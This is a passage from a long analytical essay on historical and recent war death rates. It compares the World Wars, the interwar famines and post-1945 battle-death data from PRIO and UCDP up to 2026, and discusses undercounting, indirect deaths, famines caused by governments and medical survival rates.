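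The split between soldiers and civilians is less certain than the Soviet total of 26.6 million. A team led by the Russian general Grigori Krivosheev put Soviet military losses at just over 8.6 million, a figure that Russia's state statistics service still cites, according to Meduza's *27 million lives lost* (2025). Ivlev used 19.4 million. The disagreement doesn't affect the total, because civilian deaths are calculated by subtracting military deaths from it. But it matters a great deal for databases that count only soldiers, since 19.4 million would exceed the Correlates of War total for all armies in the war combined.

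### China, the rest of Europe and the famines

Demographers can't make the same calculation for China, which had no reliable census before the war and took its first modern one only in 1953. Estimates for 1937 to 1945 range from 14 to 20 million dead, and the Chinese government uses the highest. China had about 518 million people, so a 1 per cent error in that figure could change the estimated death toll by more than 5 million.

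Famine makes the Chinese toll even less certain. A survey of wartime famines on the economics site VoxEU gives 2 million deaths in Henan province in 1942–43. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) lists 5 million for Henan and two neighbouring provinces over the whole war, and attributes them to Japanese requisitions and to floods after Chinese Nationalist forces destroyed dams. It also includes 5 million deaths in Sichuan from 1934 to 1937 among the famines associated with the Second World War, though Japan's full-scale invasion began only in July 1937. Most of those deaths were probably caused by China's internal wars or by drought.

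National death tolls already include the about six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, so adding them again would count them twice. Poland's 5.6 to 6 million dead, about a sixth of its population, include about three million Jews. The Polish and Soviet totals also overlap, because both include people who died in what had been eastern Poland.

Germany lost about 7 million people. The main dispute is over how many soldiers died. German government records list 4.3 million dead and missing, while the historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated 5.3 million deaths. Japan lost between 2.5 and 3.1 million people. According to the World Peace Foundation, 1.4 million of them were soldiers who starved, so military death counts can include many deaths from hunger.

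Several of the worst famines struck colonies. In Bengal, British forces destroyed boats and crops to slow a Japanese advance, a cyclone followed, and the authorities failed to provide relief. A survey on VoxEU gives a best estimate of 2.1 million dead, while the World Peace Foundation gives 3 million. The economist Amartya Sen made Bengal the standard example of people starving when there was enough food. The VoxEU survey disputes this and classes Bengal as a war famine, noting that official searches for hoarded food in 1943 found almost none. Famine also killed between 1.3 and 2.4 million people in Java and about a million in Vietnam.

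| Second World War deaths, in millions | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 16 | 27 |
| China, from 1937 | 14 | 20 |
| Germany, with Austria | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Poland | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Japan | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Bengal famine | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Java famine | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Vietnam famine | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All other countries, roughly | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 80 |

Matthew White's estimate of 66 million is close to the middle of this range. The older estimate that Ó Gráda starts from, 40.5 million (15 million combatants and 25.5 million civilians), is below even the sum of the lowest figures. A total that low is hard to reach without leaving out most of the Asian famines.

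### Shares and annual rates

For the First World War, the low total below adds 9.2 million soldiers' deaths to the lowest figure for civilian deaths in each country. The middle total adds Prost's figure for soldiers' deaths to 9.7 million civilian deaths, and the high total uses the roughly 15 million civilian deaths that Ó Gráda's paper implies. The annual rates average the deaths over the five calendar years from 1914 to 1918 and the seven from 1939 to 1945.

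| Estimate | Deaths | World population | Cumulative share | Per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, low | 15 million | 1.8 billion | 0.8% | 170 |
| First World War, middle | 20 million | 1.8 billion | 1.1% | 220 |
| First World War, high | 25 million | 1.8 billion | 1.4% | 280 |
| Second World War, low | 56 million | 2.3 billion | 2.4% | 350 |
| Second World War, middle | 66 million | 2.3 billion | 2.9% | 410 |
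| Second World War, high | 80 million | 2.3 billion | 3.5% | 500 |

Dating the Second World War from 1937, as in the Chinese figures, would spread the deaths over nine years and lower its annual death rates by about a fifth. The cumulative shares would stay the same.

Some famous disagreements hardly affect these results. Prost's military total differs from the lowest earlier one by 0.9 million, or 0.05 per cent of the world's population in 1914. The disputes over Bengal and over German soldiers each amount to about 0.04 per cent of the population in 1940. The Soviet dispute is much bigger, at almost half a percentage point, and the one over China adds another quarter of a point. Yet even 40.5 million deaths would mean an annual rate of 250 per 100,000.

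Whether hunger deaths are counted matters more in comparisons with recent wars, because UCDP leaves most famine deaths out. The World Peace Foundation, citing Ó Gráda, writes that hunger killed as many people in each war as direct violence did. Ó Gráda's own figures don't quite support that, since famine accounts for perhaps 30 million of his 100 million dead in the two wars combined, soldiers included. Reducing White's toll by 30% as a rough correction would lower the Second World War's rate from 410 to about 290, still nearly a hundred times the rate of recorded deaths in 2025.

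### Between the wars

Russia's civil war continued after the armistice. Krivosheev's team counted 940,000 dead in the Red Army from 1918 to 1922 and about as many on the White side, according to HistoryNet. Hunger and disease killed many more people than the fighting. The 1921–22 famine is usually estimated to have killed around 5 million, and a study that Ó Gráda cites found that typhus, cholera and smallpox were much deadlier in Russia at the time than influenza. If the civil war and its famine killed 8 million people, they added an average of about 85 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide in each of those five years.

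The rate of battle deaths fell by almost nine-tenths within a few years of the First World War, two decades before anyone had a nuclear weapon. Prost's estimate of 10 million soldiers killed in that war amounts to about 110 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Matching that rate in the mid-1920s would have taken more than two million soldiers' deaths a year, and the wars in Morocco, Mexico and China came nowhere close. Even a generous estimate of 250,000 battle deaths a year gives a rate of only 13 per 100,000.

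The fall is less certain if one counts every death that war helped to cause. China was breaking up among rival warlords, and from 1927 the Nationalists and Communists were also fighting each other. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2024) lists 10 million famine deaths in northern China between 1928 and 1930 and 2 million more in Hunan, with conflict and drought among the causes. Counting all 12 million as war deaths would bring the rate for those three years to about 200 per 100,000, not far below the rate in the First World War. Counting a quarter would bring it to 50. Nobody has a good way to choose the fraction, so on this wide measure the steep fall is clear only for 1923 to 1927.

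The Soviet famine of the early 1930s also killed millions, but Stalin's forced collectivisation of farming caused it, not a war. Spain's civil war killed roughly half a million people between 1936 and 1939, including people each side executed. That was only about 6 deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide. The great rise in war deaths began when Japan invaded China in 1937.

The death rate also fell after 1918, without nuclear weapons, so the drop immediately after 1945 can't by itself be evidence for nuclear deterrence, though the graph is often read that way. A death rate of several hundred per 100,000 falls when the war that caused it ends. The harder thing to explain is why the rate stayed low after 1945. The lull after the Russian famine lasted only about fourteen years, or less if the wars are dated differently. In *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, Vaclav Smil suggests that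 one could date the First World War from 1912 to 1921 and the Second from 1933 to 1949, which leaves eleven years between them. He counts the Second from Japan's invasion of Manchuria, but that began in 1931.

### How much of the century's killing the two wars account for

Cold Takes calculates that the Second World War accounts for a third of the twentieth century's deaths from wars and atrocities, which would put the total at about 200 million. That total includes deaths under Mao (20 per cent) and Stalin (10 per cent), which mostly had nothing to do with war. Without them, about 140 million deaths remain.

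White's 66 million deaths for the Second World War and 15 to 20 million for the First make up around 60 per cent of those 140 million. The two wars spanned twelve calendar years. Their share of the century's war deaths is approximate, because the 140 million still includes some killings outside war and omits wars too small for White's list of the hundred deadliest events.

The same adjustment lowers the century's average from 81 deaths per 100,000 people a year to about 57 for war alone. Without the two World Wars, the average would be between 22 and 24.

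## How has the death rate moved since 1945?

Soldiers alone died at a rate of about 103 per 100,000 people a year in the Second World War. Since 1945, the annual rate of battle deaths has peaked at about 23, during the Korean War. It fell to about 0.2 in 2005 and had risen to 1.9 by 2025.

| Year | Deadliest wars | Battle deaths | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Korea | about 575,000 | 23 |
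| Late 1950s | Algeria | about 60,000 | 2 |
| Late 1960s | Vietnam | about 350,000 | 10 |
| 1984 | Iran–Iraq, Afghanistan | over 204,000 | over 4 |
| 1999 | Ethiopia–Eritrea, Congo | 134,000 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | No large war | 19,400 | 0.3 |
| 2005 | No large war | about 12,000 | 0.2 |
| 2016 | Syria | about 86,000 | 1.2 |
| 2019 | Afghanistan | 52,600 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | Ethiopia, Ukraine | 276,900 | 3.5 |
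| 2025 | Ukraine | 153,600 | 1.9 |

The figures up to 2002 are based on PRIO's data and the later ones on UCDP's. The rates in the first three rows and for 2016 come from HumanProgress, a website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The death counts in those rows are the rates multiplied by world population, so they are only rough.

### From Korea to the low of the 2000s

The peak of 23 battle deaths per 100,000 people much more likely came in 1950 than in 1953, the year HumanProgress gives. The *Human Security Report 2005* gives an average of more than 38,000 battle deaths per conflict for 1950. With 15 conflicts, a plausible number for that year, the total would be about 570,000 deaths, or 23 per 100,000 people. In 1953 the fighting in Korea lasted only until the July armistice, and the front had hardly moved for two years.

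The death rate was already high before the Korean War. PRIO puts battle deaths in the Chinese civil war from 1946 to 1949 at 1.2 million, or about 12 a year per 100,000 people worldwide from that war alone. The Korean War began less than a year after the Communist victory in China.

The rate fell to about 2 by the late 1950s, before the Vietnam War pushed it back up to about 10. The yearly toll has not reached half a million since the Korean armistice, according to the *Human Security Report 2005*. Until the mid-1970s, most of the world's battle deaths occurred in East and Southeast Asia. That region then went from the deadliest in the world to one without a major war, and the Middle East, Africa, and Central and South Asia became the deadliest regions.

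The peak of the 1980s is harder to determine. Obermeier and Rustad (2023), in *Conflict Trends*, counted more than 204,000 battle deaths in 2022 and reported that this was the highest total since 1984. So 1984 must have had at least about that many, in a world of 4.8 billion people. That puts the rate above 4 per 100,000, well below the rate during the Vietnam years.

The death rate can change quickly. PRIO counted 97,893 war deaths in 1998, 134,242 in 1999, 99,536 in 2000, 42,068 in 2001 and 19,368 in 2002, a fall of 86 per cent from 1999 to 2002. Writers in the mid-2000s who took the low figures as the new normal were relying on only a few years with low death counts.

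### Which kinds of war became less deadly

UCDP sorts state-based conflicts into four types, which Pettersson defines in the codebook:

- An *interstate* conflict has governments on both sides.
- In a *civil* conflict, a government fights rebels at home.
- A civil conflict becomes *internationalised* when another government sends troops to fight in it. Sending weapons is not enough. Afghanistan in the 1980s qualifies because of the Soviet army, and would not have qualified on the strength of American missiles for the rebels.
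- In a *colonial* conflict (UCDP's word is "extrasystemic"), a government fights to keep a territory outside its own borders, as France did in Algeria.

Five wars caused more than half of all battle deaths between 1946 and 2002, so the type of war responsible for each fall in the death rate depends largely on what types of war those five were.

| War | Type | Battle deaths (PRIO) | Average per 100,000 a year |
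|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1946–49 | Civil | 1.2 million | 12 |
| Korea, 1950–53 | Interstate | 1.25 million | 12 |
| Vietnam, 1955–75 | Civil with foreign troops, later interstate | 2.1 million | 3 |
| Iran–Iraq, 1980–88 | Interstate | 0.64 million | 1.5 |
| Afghanistan, 1978–2002 | Civil, with foreign troops for much of the time | 0.56 million | 0.4 |

Lacina and Gleditsch attribute the decline up to 2002 mainly to falling deaths in interstate and internationalised civil conflicts, and the table supports this. The drop after 1953 came from the end of the Korean War, an interstate war. The drop after 1975 came from the end of the Vietnam War, in which the United States and several of its allies had fought. At the end of the 1980s, Iran and Iraq stopped fighting and the Soviet army left Afghanistan. The end of the border war between Ethiopia and Eritrea also explains much of the fall after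 1999.

The exception is the Chinese Civil War, an ordinary civil war but the largest of the period. Its end should have brought the death rate down sharply, but deaths in the Korean War masked the drop.

Deaths fell in roughly the kinds of war that nuclear weapons might deter. The threat of nuclear retaliation could stop a government from attacking another state or sending an army abroad, but it is hard to see how it would prevent a rebellion at home. However, nuclear-armed states sent their own troops to three of the five wars in the table: the Americans to Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviets to Afghanistan. The later falls could also be due to the end of the Cold War instead. Lacina and colleagues found a second decline after it ended, when both superpowers kept their nuclear weapons but lost their main reason for fighting through other countries.

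### Syria, Tigray and Ukraine

Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, ended the quiet period. According to PRIO, every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly all earlier years since the Cold War. In 2016 the rate of battle deaths was about 1.2 per 100,000 people, six times the 2005 rate but still far below the rates during the Cold War's big wars.

The death rate then fell for several years as the fighting in Syria and Iraq died down. Pettersson and Öberg (2020), in *Organized violence, 1989–2019*, counted almost 75,600 deaths in all organised violence in 2019, the fewest since the Syrian war began. Afghanistan accounted for more than 31,200 of them. *The Peace That Never Came*, a series of blog posts based on UCDP data, puts battle deaths in state-based conflicts at 52,610, which is 0.7 per 100,000 people.

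The death rate stopped falling in 2021. Obermeier (2022), in *Trends in State-Based Armed Conflict*, traced 85 per cent of that year's battle deaths to five wars, in Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen. The Ethiopian war, between the government and the rulers of the northern region of Tigray, grew far worse in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. According to PRIO, more people died in battle in Ethiopia that year than in Ukraine and six other wars combined, although Ukraine received most of the world's attention.

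The first figures for 2022 were much too low. Uppsala University's *Number of deaths in armed conflicts has doubled* (2023) put battle deaths in the two wars at 180,000 or more and warned that new information would probably change the count a good deal. UCDP, which revises its past figures every year, has since raised its estimate for Ethiopia in 2022 from just over 100,000 to 162,453.

| | First count | Later count | Change |
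|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, battle deaths in state-based conflicts | 204,000 | 276,900 | +36% |
| 2022, all organised violence | 237,000 | 317,000 | +34% |
| 2024, all organised violence | almost 160,000 | 188,000 | +18% |

The later total for 2022 comes from Poleg's *Deaths in Organized Violence*, a chart of current UCDP data. For 2024, the first count comes from *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025), and the later one comes from PRIO. Revisions this large can change how recent years compare. If the 2025 total rises by as much as the 2022 total did, it will reach about 328,000 and exceed the 2022 total.

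News reports differ on whether war deaths recently peaked in 2021 or 2022, but the peak must be 2022 if 317,000 people died that year. About 245,000 died in 2025, which Uppsala University ranks second among the years since 1994, so only one of those years can have been worse. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) instead names 1994 and 2021 as the only years since the Cold War with more deaths than 2025, perhaps because the Ethiopian war was already very deadly in 2021.

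*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) lists 2021, 2022 and 2024 as the years since the Cold War that surpassed 2025 when only battle deaths are counted. The comparison excludes the earlier part of the series, which starts in 1946, because the Korean and Vietnam wars had far higher tolls.

### The figures for 2025

UCDP's total for 2025 breaks down as follows, with world population at 8.2 billion.

| | Deaths | Per 100,000 |
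|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in state-based conflicts | 153,600 | 1.9 |
| – of these, Russia and Ukraine | 94,700 | 1.2 |
| One-sided violence | 76,500 | 0.9 |
| Conflicts between non-government groups | 14,500 | 0.2 |
| All organised violence | 244,600 | 3.0 |

Some accounts of 2025 give 255,000 deaths instead of 245,000. The higher number comes from the abstract of the PRIO report, in which Rustad writes of "more than 255,000 fatalities". The same abstract gives 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence and 14,500 from non-state conflicts, exactly as UCDP does. State-based conflicts would then need about 164,000 battle deaths to make up the difference, but the report's own summary puts them at 153,000 and the total at 245,000. The 255,000 is probably a slip, and 245,000 is the figure to use. (The PRIO summary also calls all 245,000 "battle-related deaths", although almost a third of these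 people died in massacres and other deliberate killings of civilians.)

The rise from 188,000 deaths in 2024 seems to come mainly from Sudan, though PRIO attributes it to the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan together. Deaths from one-sided violence rose by about 62,000, from 14,200 to 76,500, more than the total increase of 57,000. Most of these people died in Sudan, where paramilitary forces captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur in October 2025 and killed tens of thousands of civilians. Battle deaths in state-based conflicts fell slightly from the revised 2024 figure.

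The death rate rose between 2024 and 2025 only on the wider measure, from 2.3 to 3.0 per 100,000. On the narrow measure, it stayed at about 1.9.

#### More conflicts, fewer deaths in each

There were 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946. Eight were between states, also the most since 1946, up from two in 2023 and four in 2024. They included clashes between India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Israel and Iran. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the highest number of such conflicts since 1992.

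The number of conflicts is an imperfect measure of how far war has spread. Obermeier and Rustad counted 55 state-based conflicts in 38 countries in 2022. In 2025 there were 65 in 35 countries. Rustad notes that only 16 of the 35 countries had a single conflict, while Myanmar had five separate civil conflicts. A government fighting five rebel groups over five territories adds five conflicts to the count, but it would add only one if the groups were fighting for the same cause.

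UCDP also adds and removes small conflicts when it revises its data. Davies and colleagues originally counted 61 state-based conflicts in 2024. Rustad later reported 65 in 2025, six more than in any earlier year. That leaves at most 59 for 2024, so UCDP must have removed at least two from that year's list.

Here is how the 2025 rate of 1.9 compares with earlier ones:

- It is a twelfth of the rate in 1950. Matching that rate would have taken about 1.9 million battle deaths.
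- It is about a fifth of the rate around 1970, if the rounded figure for the late 1960s is a fair guide.
- It is roughly ten times the rate in 2005.

The rate of recorded battle deaths in 2025 was about the same as in the late 1950s. By this measure, war is much less deadly now than it was during the Korean and Vietnam wars, but the quiet years between those wars were no deadlier than 2025 and less deadly than 2022.

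Interstate and internationalised civil conflicts account for most of the decline in the death rate up to 2002 and most of the recent rise. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone caused 62 per cent of battle deaths in 2025. The civil war in Tigray was internationalised because Eritrean troops fought on the Ethiopian government's side.

### How many deaths are missing?

According to Pettersson, UCDP's best estimates are very unlikely to be too high. The errors are therefore mostly undercounts, and they could in principle hide a return to Cold War death rates. Their size varies greatly from war to war.

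Civilian deaths in Ukraine are fairly well documented. UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) counts at least 1,396 civilians killed there in the first half of 2026. UCDP's preliminary figure for the same months, which Our World in Data publishes, is 1,280. The two counts were made separately and differ by less than a tenth, so they probably aren't missing most of the deaths, although information from Russian-occupied territory is limited for both.

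Soldiers' deaths are a bigger source of uncertainty because neither army publishes reliable figures for its losses. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that up to 325,000 Russian and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died since February 2022. That averages at most about 120,000 a year, modestly more than UCDP's 94,700 for 2025.

Most counts of the dead in Gaza start from the lists of its health ministry, which lost much of its ability to register deaths as hospitals closed. In a study published in *The Lancet* in January 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlap between three lists of names: the ministry's hospital records, its online survey of families, and obituaries on social media. For example, if one list has 1,000 names and another has 800, with 400 on both, the first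 list includes half the people on the second. It therefore probably includes half of all the dead, and the true total would be about 2,000.

Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated that injuries had killed about 64,000 people by the end of June 2024, 1.7 times the ministry's count of about 38,000. Their estimate depends on how well the statistical models account for some deaths being more likely than others to appear on every list.

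**Sudan.** Very little of the killing in Sudan is recorded. In 2024, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine used a similar method to estimate that 26,000 people died from violence in Khartoum state, which includes the capital, in the first 14 months of the war. That was more than the monitoring group ACLED had recorded for the entire country. Nobody has a comparable estimate for all of Sudan in 2025. UCDP's count for El Fasher is already very high, but deaths in ordinary fighting elsewhere could be several times the recorded number.

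Estimates of deaths in the Tigray war differ more than those for any other recent war, partly because they measure different things. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, cites a peer-reviewed estimate by University of London researchers of 102,000 excess deaths between November 2020 and the middle of 2022, 72 per cent of them from violence. A group at Ghent University had earlier put civilian deaths at 300,000 to 600,000. Negash (2023) explains that the group lowered its range to between 162,000 and 378,000 after concluding that the famine classifications it relied on had exaggerated deaths from hunger. The African Union's mediator, Olusegun Obasanjo, has spoken of 600,000 dead.

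The Ghent figures include people who died of hunger and lack of medical care, so they don't show that UCDP missed that many battle deaths. But UCDP's count for Ethiopia covers mostly soldiers and the Ghent count covers civilians, so adding the two roughly indicates the wider toll, with little double counting.

The next table shows the rates recalculated with these higher figures. For Tigray, the Ghent estimates are split equally between the two years of the war.

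| | Deaths | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, recorded battle deaths | 276,900 | 3.5 |
| 2022, plus Tigray civilians, low Ghent estimate | 358,000 | 4.5 |
| 2022, plus Tigray civilians, high Ghent estimate | 466,000 | 5.8 |
| 2025, recorded battle deaths | 153,600 | 1.9 |
| 2025, with 120,000 in Ukraine and all other conflicts multiplied by 1.7 | 220,000 | 2.7 |
| 2025, all recorded battle deaths doubled | 307,000 | 3.7 |
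| 2025, all organised violence doubled | 489,000 | 6.0 |

Applying the Gaza factor of 1.7 to every war outside Ukraine is crude, and the factor may be too low for Sudan. Another 100,000 unrecorded violent deaths in Sudan in 2025 would add 1.2 to the rate, but only an enormous undercount would bring it back to 23. The rate in the last row is only about a quarter of the 1950 rate, even though it includes massacres, which the 1950 figure leaves out. Some battle deaths in 1950 surely went unrecorded too, so correcting only the recent figures makes the fall look smaller than it was.

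At the higher figures of 5.8 or 6.0, the worst recent years would have more than half the death rate of the late 1960s, instead of a fifth or a third of it. But this again compares a broad recent count with a narrow older one, which leaves out deaths from hunger, disease and massacres in Vietnam and its neighbours.

Multiplying recorded deaths by a correction factor can easily produce wrong estimates. The World Health Organization (WHO) published estimates of war deaths for 1998 to 2002 that were between two and nine times PRIO's figures for battle deaths. Its figure for 1998 was 588,000, or almost 10 per 100,000, which would make that year as deadly as the height of the Vietnam War. The *Human Security Report 2005* could find no explanation of the adjustment factor WHO appeared to use, or of why it changed from year to year. WHO cut its figure for 2000 from 310,000 to 235,000 and later stopped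 publishing the series. The studies of Gaza and Khartoum are much better evidence because they start from the names of people who died, but each covers one place and a limited period.

### What is known of 2026

UCDP provisionally registered almost twice as many deaths in the first four months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The full-year total would not necessarily double, because the comparison leaves out the massacre in El Fasher, which came late in 2025. Without El Fasher's roughly 60,000 dead, the 2025 total would be about 185,000. If the early pace lasted all year, the 2026 total would be about twice that, 370,000, or 4.5 per 100,000 people, which would be more than in 2022.

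The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since February. Rustad treats the war as a continuation of the rise in interstate conflict. No good count of its dead exists yet. Our World in Data's preliminary data for January to June include only about 450 identified civilian deaths in all interstate wars outside Europe, including this one. UCDP has not yet been able to classify many of the victims as soldiers or civilians, so this number is bound to be too low. The war would need to kill about 83,000 people in a year to raise the world death rate by 1 per 100,000.

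Lebanon has 4,365 recorded deaths for the same six months. UCDP classes nearly all of them as deaths in a civil conflict, presumably the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah. For 3,346 of these people, the data do not show whether they were civilians or fighters.

UCDP had counted 39 active state-based conflicts by the end of June, compared with 31 at the end of March. More will pass the threshold of 25 deaths as the year goes on. One-sided violence has fallen steeply so far, with 2,937 recorded deaths worldwide in six months. Quarterly figures are often underestimates, though, and large massacres can take months to document.

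## Does the fall survive other ways of counting?

The annual rate of battle deaths fell from 23 per 100,000 people in 1950 to 1.9 in 2025. Those figures exclude people who starved because of a war, people whom governments killed outside war, and soldiers who survived wounds that would once have been fatal. The rate also fell partly because world population more than tripled. Adjusting for these factors changes the size of the fall, and including famines caused by governments moves its date from 1945 to the early 1960s.

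### Indirect deaths

The biggest dispute over indirect deaths concerns the Democratic Republic of Congo. The International Rescue Committee, an American aid organisation, estimated from a series of mortality surveys that 5.4 million more people died there between August 1998 and April 2007 than would have died without the war. Most of them died of disease and hunger. Averaged over that period, these deaths come to about 10 a year per 100,000 of the world's population, while the rate for recorded battle deaths fell as low as 0.2.

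The Committee assumed a peacetime baseline of 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people a month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Its results for Katana, a mostly rural district of 345,000 people, show how much the count of excess deaths depends on that baseline. *Assessing the impact of humanitarian assistance in the health sector* reports that the death rate there fell from 4.9 to 2.8 and then to 1.9 after the Committee began supplying clinics and clean water. The last rate still means about 140 excess deaths a month if the baseline is 1.5, but none if it is 2.0.

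The Human Security Report Project made this objection to the national estimate. Congo was poorer than most of Africa before the war, so its normal death rate was probably above average. Raising the baseline by half a death per 1,000 people a month, to 2.0, cuts the toll for May 2001 to April 2007 from 2.8 million to under 0.9 million. Among some 55 million people over six years, that increase accounts for about two million deaths. The other 2.6 million deaths in the estimate come from two early surveys of eastern Congo, and the Project objected that their districts were not chosen to represent the region.

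Two Belgian demographers, André Lambert and Louis Lohlé-Tart, used census and voter-registration data instead and estimated only about 200,000 excess deaths from 1998 to 2004. That would add 0.5 per 100,000 to the world rate instead of 10. Congo has not held a census since 1984, so their estimate also rests on weak data. The 5.4 million figure looks too high, but nobody has established the right number.

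Official statistics can also miss a disaster. Gang, O'Keeffe and Roberts (2023), in *Cross-sectional survey in Central African Republic finds mortality 4-times higher*, compared their own household survey with UN figures that gave no sign of a health emergency. (Roberts had led the early Congo surveys.)

#### A worldwide estimate

Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, avoided choosing a baseline for each war. They compared each country with itself, in years that followed a war and years that did not, using data on 193 countries from 1990 to 2017. In simplified form, their model is:

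> civilian death rate = effect of conflict in the previous year + other measured causes + a constant for the country + a constant for the year

The other causes include income, schooling, urbanisation and drought. Jawad and colleagues removed battle deaths from the mortality figures so that the same deaths could not appear on both sides of the equation. They counted a country as at war if a single conflict killed at least 1,000 people there in the year. War raised the civilian death rate by 81.5 per 100,000 people, which they estimate amounts to 29.4 million deaths over the whole period (95 per cent interval 22.1 to 36.6 million). Infectious disease, malnutrition and deaths around childbirth account for 21 million of them.

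The 29.4 million deaths, spread over 28 years, add about 16 per 100,000 to the world's annual death rate, many times the rate from recorded battle deaths. But the estimate is much less certain than its interval suggests. The interval for the effect of war runs from 14.3 to 148.8, and scaling the total in proportion gives a range of 5 to 54 million deaths. With a different list of conflicts, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

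The way the total is calculated also makes it likely to be too high. A rise of 81.5 per 100,000 produces 29.4 million deaths only if the average country at war had about 108 million inhabitants, three times the size of an average country. Very large countries with local wars must therefore account for much of the total. India is the obvious candidate, and fighting in Kashmir is unlikely to have raised the death rate a thousand miles to the south. Another version of the model, in which each recorded violent death goes with 1.8 indirect ones, gives a much lower total. UCDP recorded two or three million violent deaths in those years, which would imply about 4 to 5 million indirect deaths.

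Counting indirect deaths doesn't overturn the fall from the World Wars. White's rate for the Second World War, 410 per 100,000, already includes deaths from hunger and disease. Adding the 16 indirect deaths per 100,000 to recorded deaths gives about 18 for 1990–2017, a roughly 23-fold fall. If indirect deaths were at the top of the wider range, 54 million, the fall would still be 13-fold.

It is harder to establish whether the rate kept falling after 1950, because nobody has a comparable estimate for the early Cold War. Those decades also had wars with many indirect deaths. In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017) cite about a million deaths in Nigeria's Biafran war, of which only 50,000 to 75,000 were of combatants. The war lasted from 1967 to 1970, though they misdate it to the 1950s. It added about 11 deaths per 100,000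 people a year to the world rate, roughly as much as the highest estimate for Congo. Adding indirect deaths only to recent wars would hide a decline that may well have happened.

### Killing and famine by governments

Probably the deadliest famine in history began at the end of the 1950s, a period that looks peaceful in the battle-death data, with a rate of about 2 per 100,000. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years, took farmers off the land while officials seized grain based on invented harvest figures. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million, and 30 million is a common middle figure.

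| Event | Deaths | Added to the world rate, per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet famine, 1946–47 | 1–1.5 million | 20–30 |
| Great Leap famine, 1959–61 | 15–45 million | 170–500 |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–79 | 1.5–2 million | 10–13 |

Without these deaths, the curve for 1945 to 1980 peaks during the Korean War, falls to a trough in the late 1950s and reaches a lower peak during the Vietnam War. If they are included, the trough ends in a spike of around 330 per 100,000 in 1959–61, which is not far below the average for the Second World War and more than ten times the Korean War peak. Cambodia adds another peak in the late 1970s, as high as the one for Vietnam.

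Counting the victims of Stalin's rule has the opposite effect on the trend. Most of them died before 1945, in the famine of the early 1930s, the executions of 1937–38 and the labour camps, so they raise the starting point and make the later fall look bigger.

Averages show the net effect better. White's ranking attributes about 40 million deaths to Mao and 20 million to Stalin. The two World Wars and the part of Stalin's toll that fell before 1945 add up to roughly 100 million deaths from 1914 to 1945, or 150 per 100,000 people a year. From 1946 to 1980, battle deaths alone averaged perhaps 6 per 100,000 a year, but including Mao's victims, the Soviet famine and Cambodia raises the average to about 43.

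The rate still falls, by about 70 per cent between the two periods, but the lasting drop comes after 1961. From this curve alone, one would not pick 1945 as the turning point.

Authors disagree about including these deaths mainly because they are asking different questions. GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?*, an earlier post using White's tolls, is about how likely a person was to die by violence of any kind, so it doesn't matter whether the government responsible was at war. The post suggests that as states grew stronger, they suppressed everyday murder but became capable of far larger atrocities. The World Wars, Stalin and Mao together killed an average of about 50 people per 100,000 a year over the twentieth century, comparable to the homicide rate in the most violent countries today.

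Pinker treats the same atrocities as part of the history of violence, but attributes them largely to ideologies that have since lost their appeal. Conflict researchers leave most of them out because they define war as fighting between at least two armed sides, and Chinese villagers had no army. Historians also disagree about whether the Great Leap deaths were intentional. Some call them killings because officials kept taking grain from people they knew were starving, while others describe a catastrophic policy failure.

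Cambodia is a borderline case. The Khmer Rouge took power through a civil war and lost it to a Vietnamese invasion, and they executed a large share of their victims. UCDP would class many of those executions as one-sided violence, but it doesn't count killings in custody, so it would exclude the prisoners murdered at Tuol Sleng, the regime's best-known prison.

It makes sense to leave government famines out of the count when the argument is about nuclear weapons, because a threat of nuclear retaliation can't stop a government from starving its own people. The Soviet Union and China both built the bomb under the leaders responsible for these deaths. But anyone who calls the decades after 1945 peaceful for humanity as a whole has to include them.

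### Medicine

In 1916, a soldier shot through the thigh often bled to death. Today a tourniquet and a helicopter may save him, and he is then not counted as a battle death. Fazal (2014) argues in *Dead Wrong?* that healthier recruits, better surgery and control of bleeding, faster evacuation, and body armour have made war less fatal without necessarily making it less frequent.

Her main evidence is the number of soldiers wounded for each one killed. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, gives a historical ratio of about 3 to 1 and a recent American ratio of between 10 to 1 and 17 to 1. The change is smaller across all armies. Mogensen quotes her finding that the ratio rose from under 2 in 1750 to over 6 today.

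A war with 4,000 casualties, dead and wounded together, has 1,000 dead if three people are wounded for each one killed. If ten are wounded for each one killed, the same number of casualties includes about 360 dead, which is below the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths that Correlates of War uses. Better medicine can therefore remove whole wars from a database as well as lower the death count.

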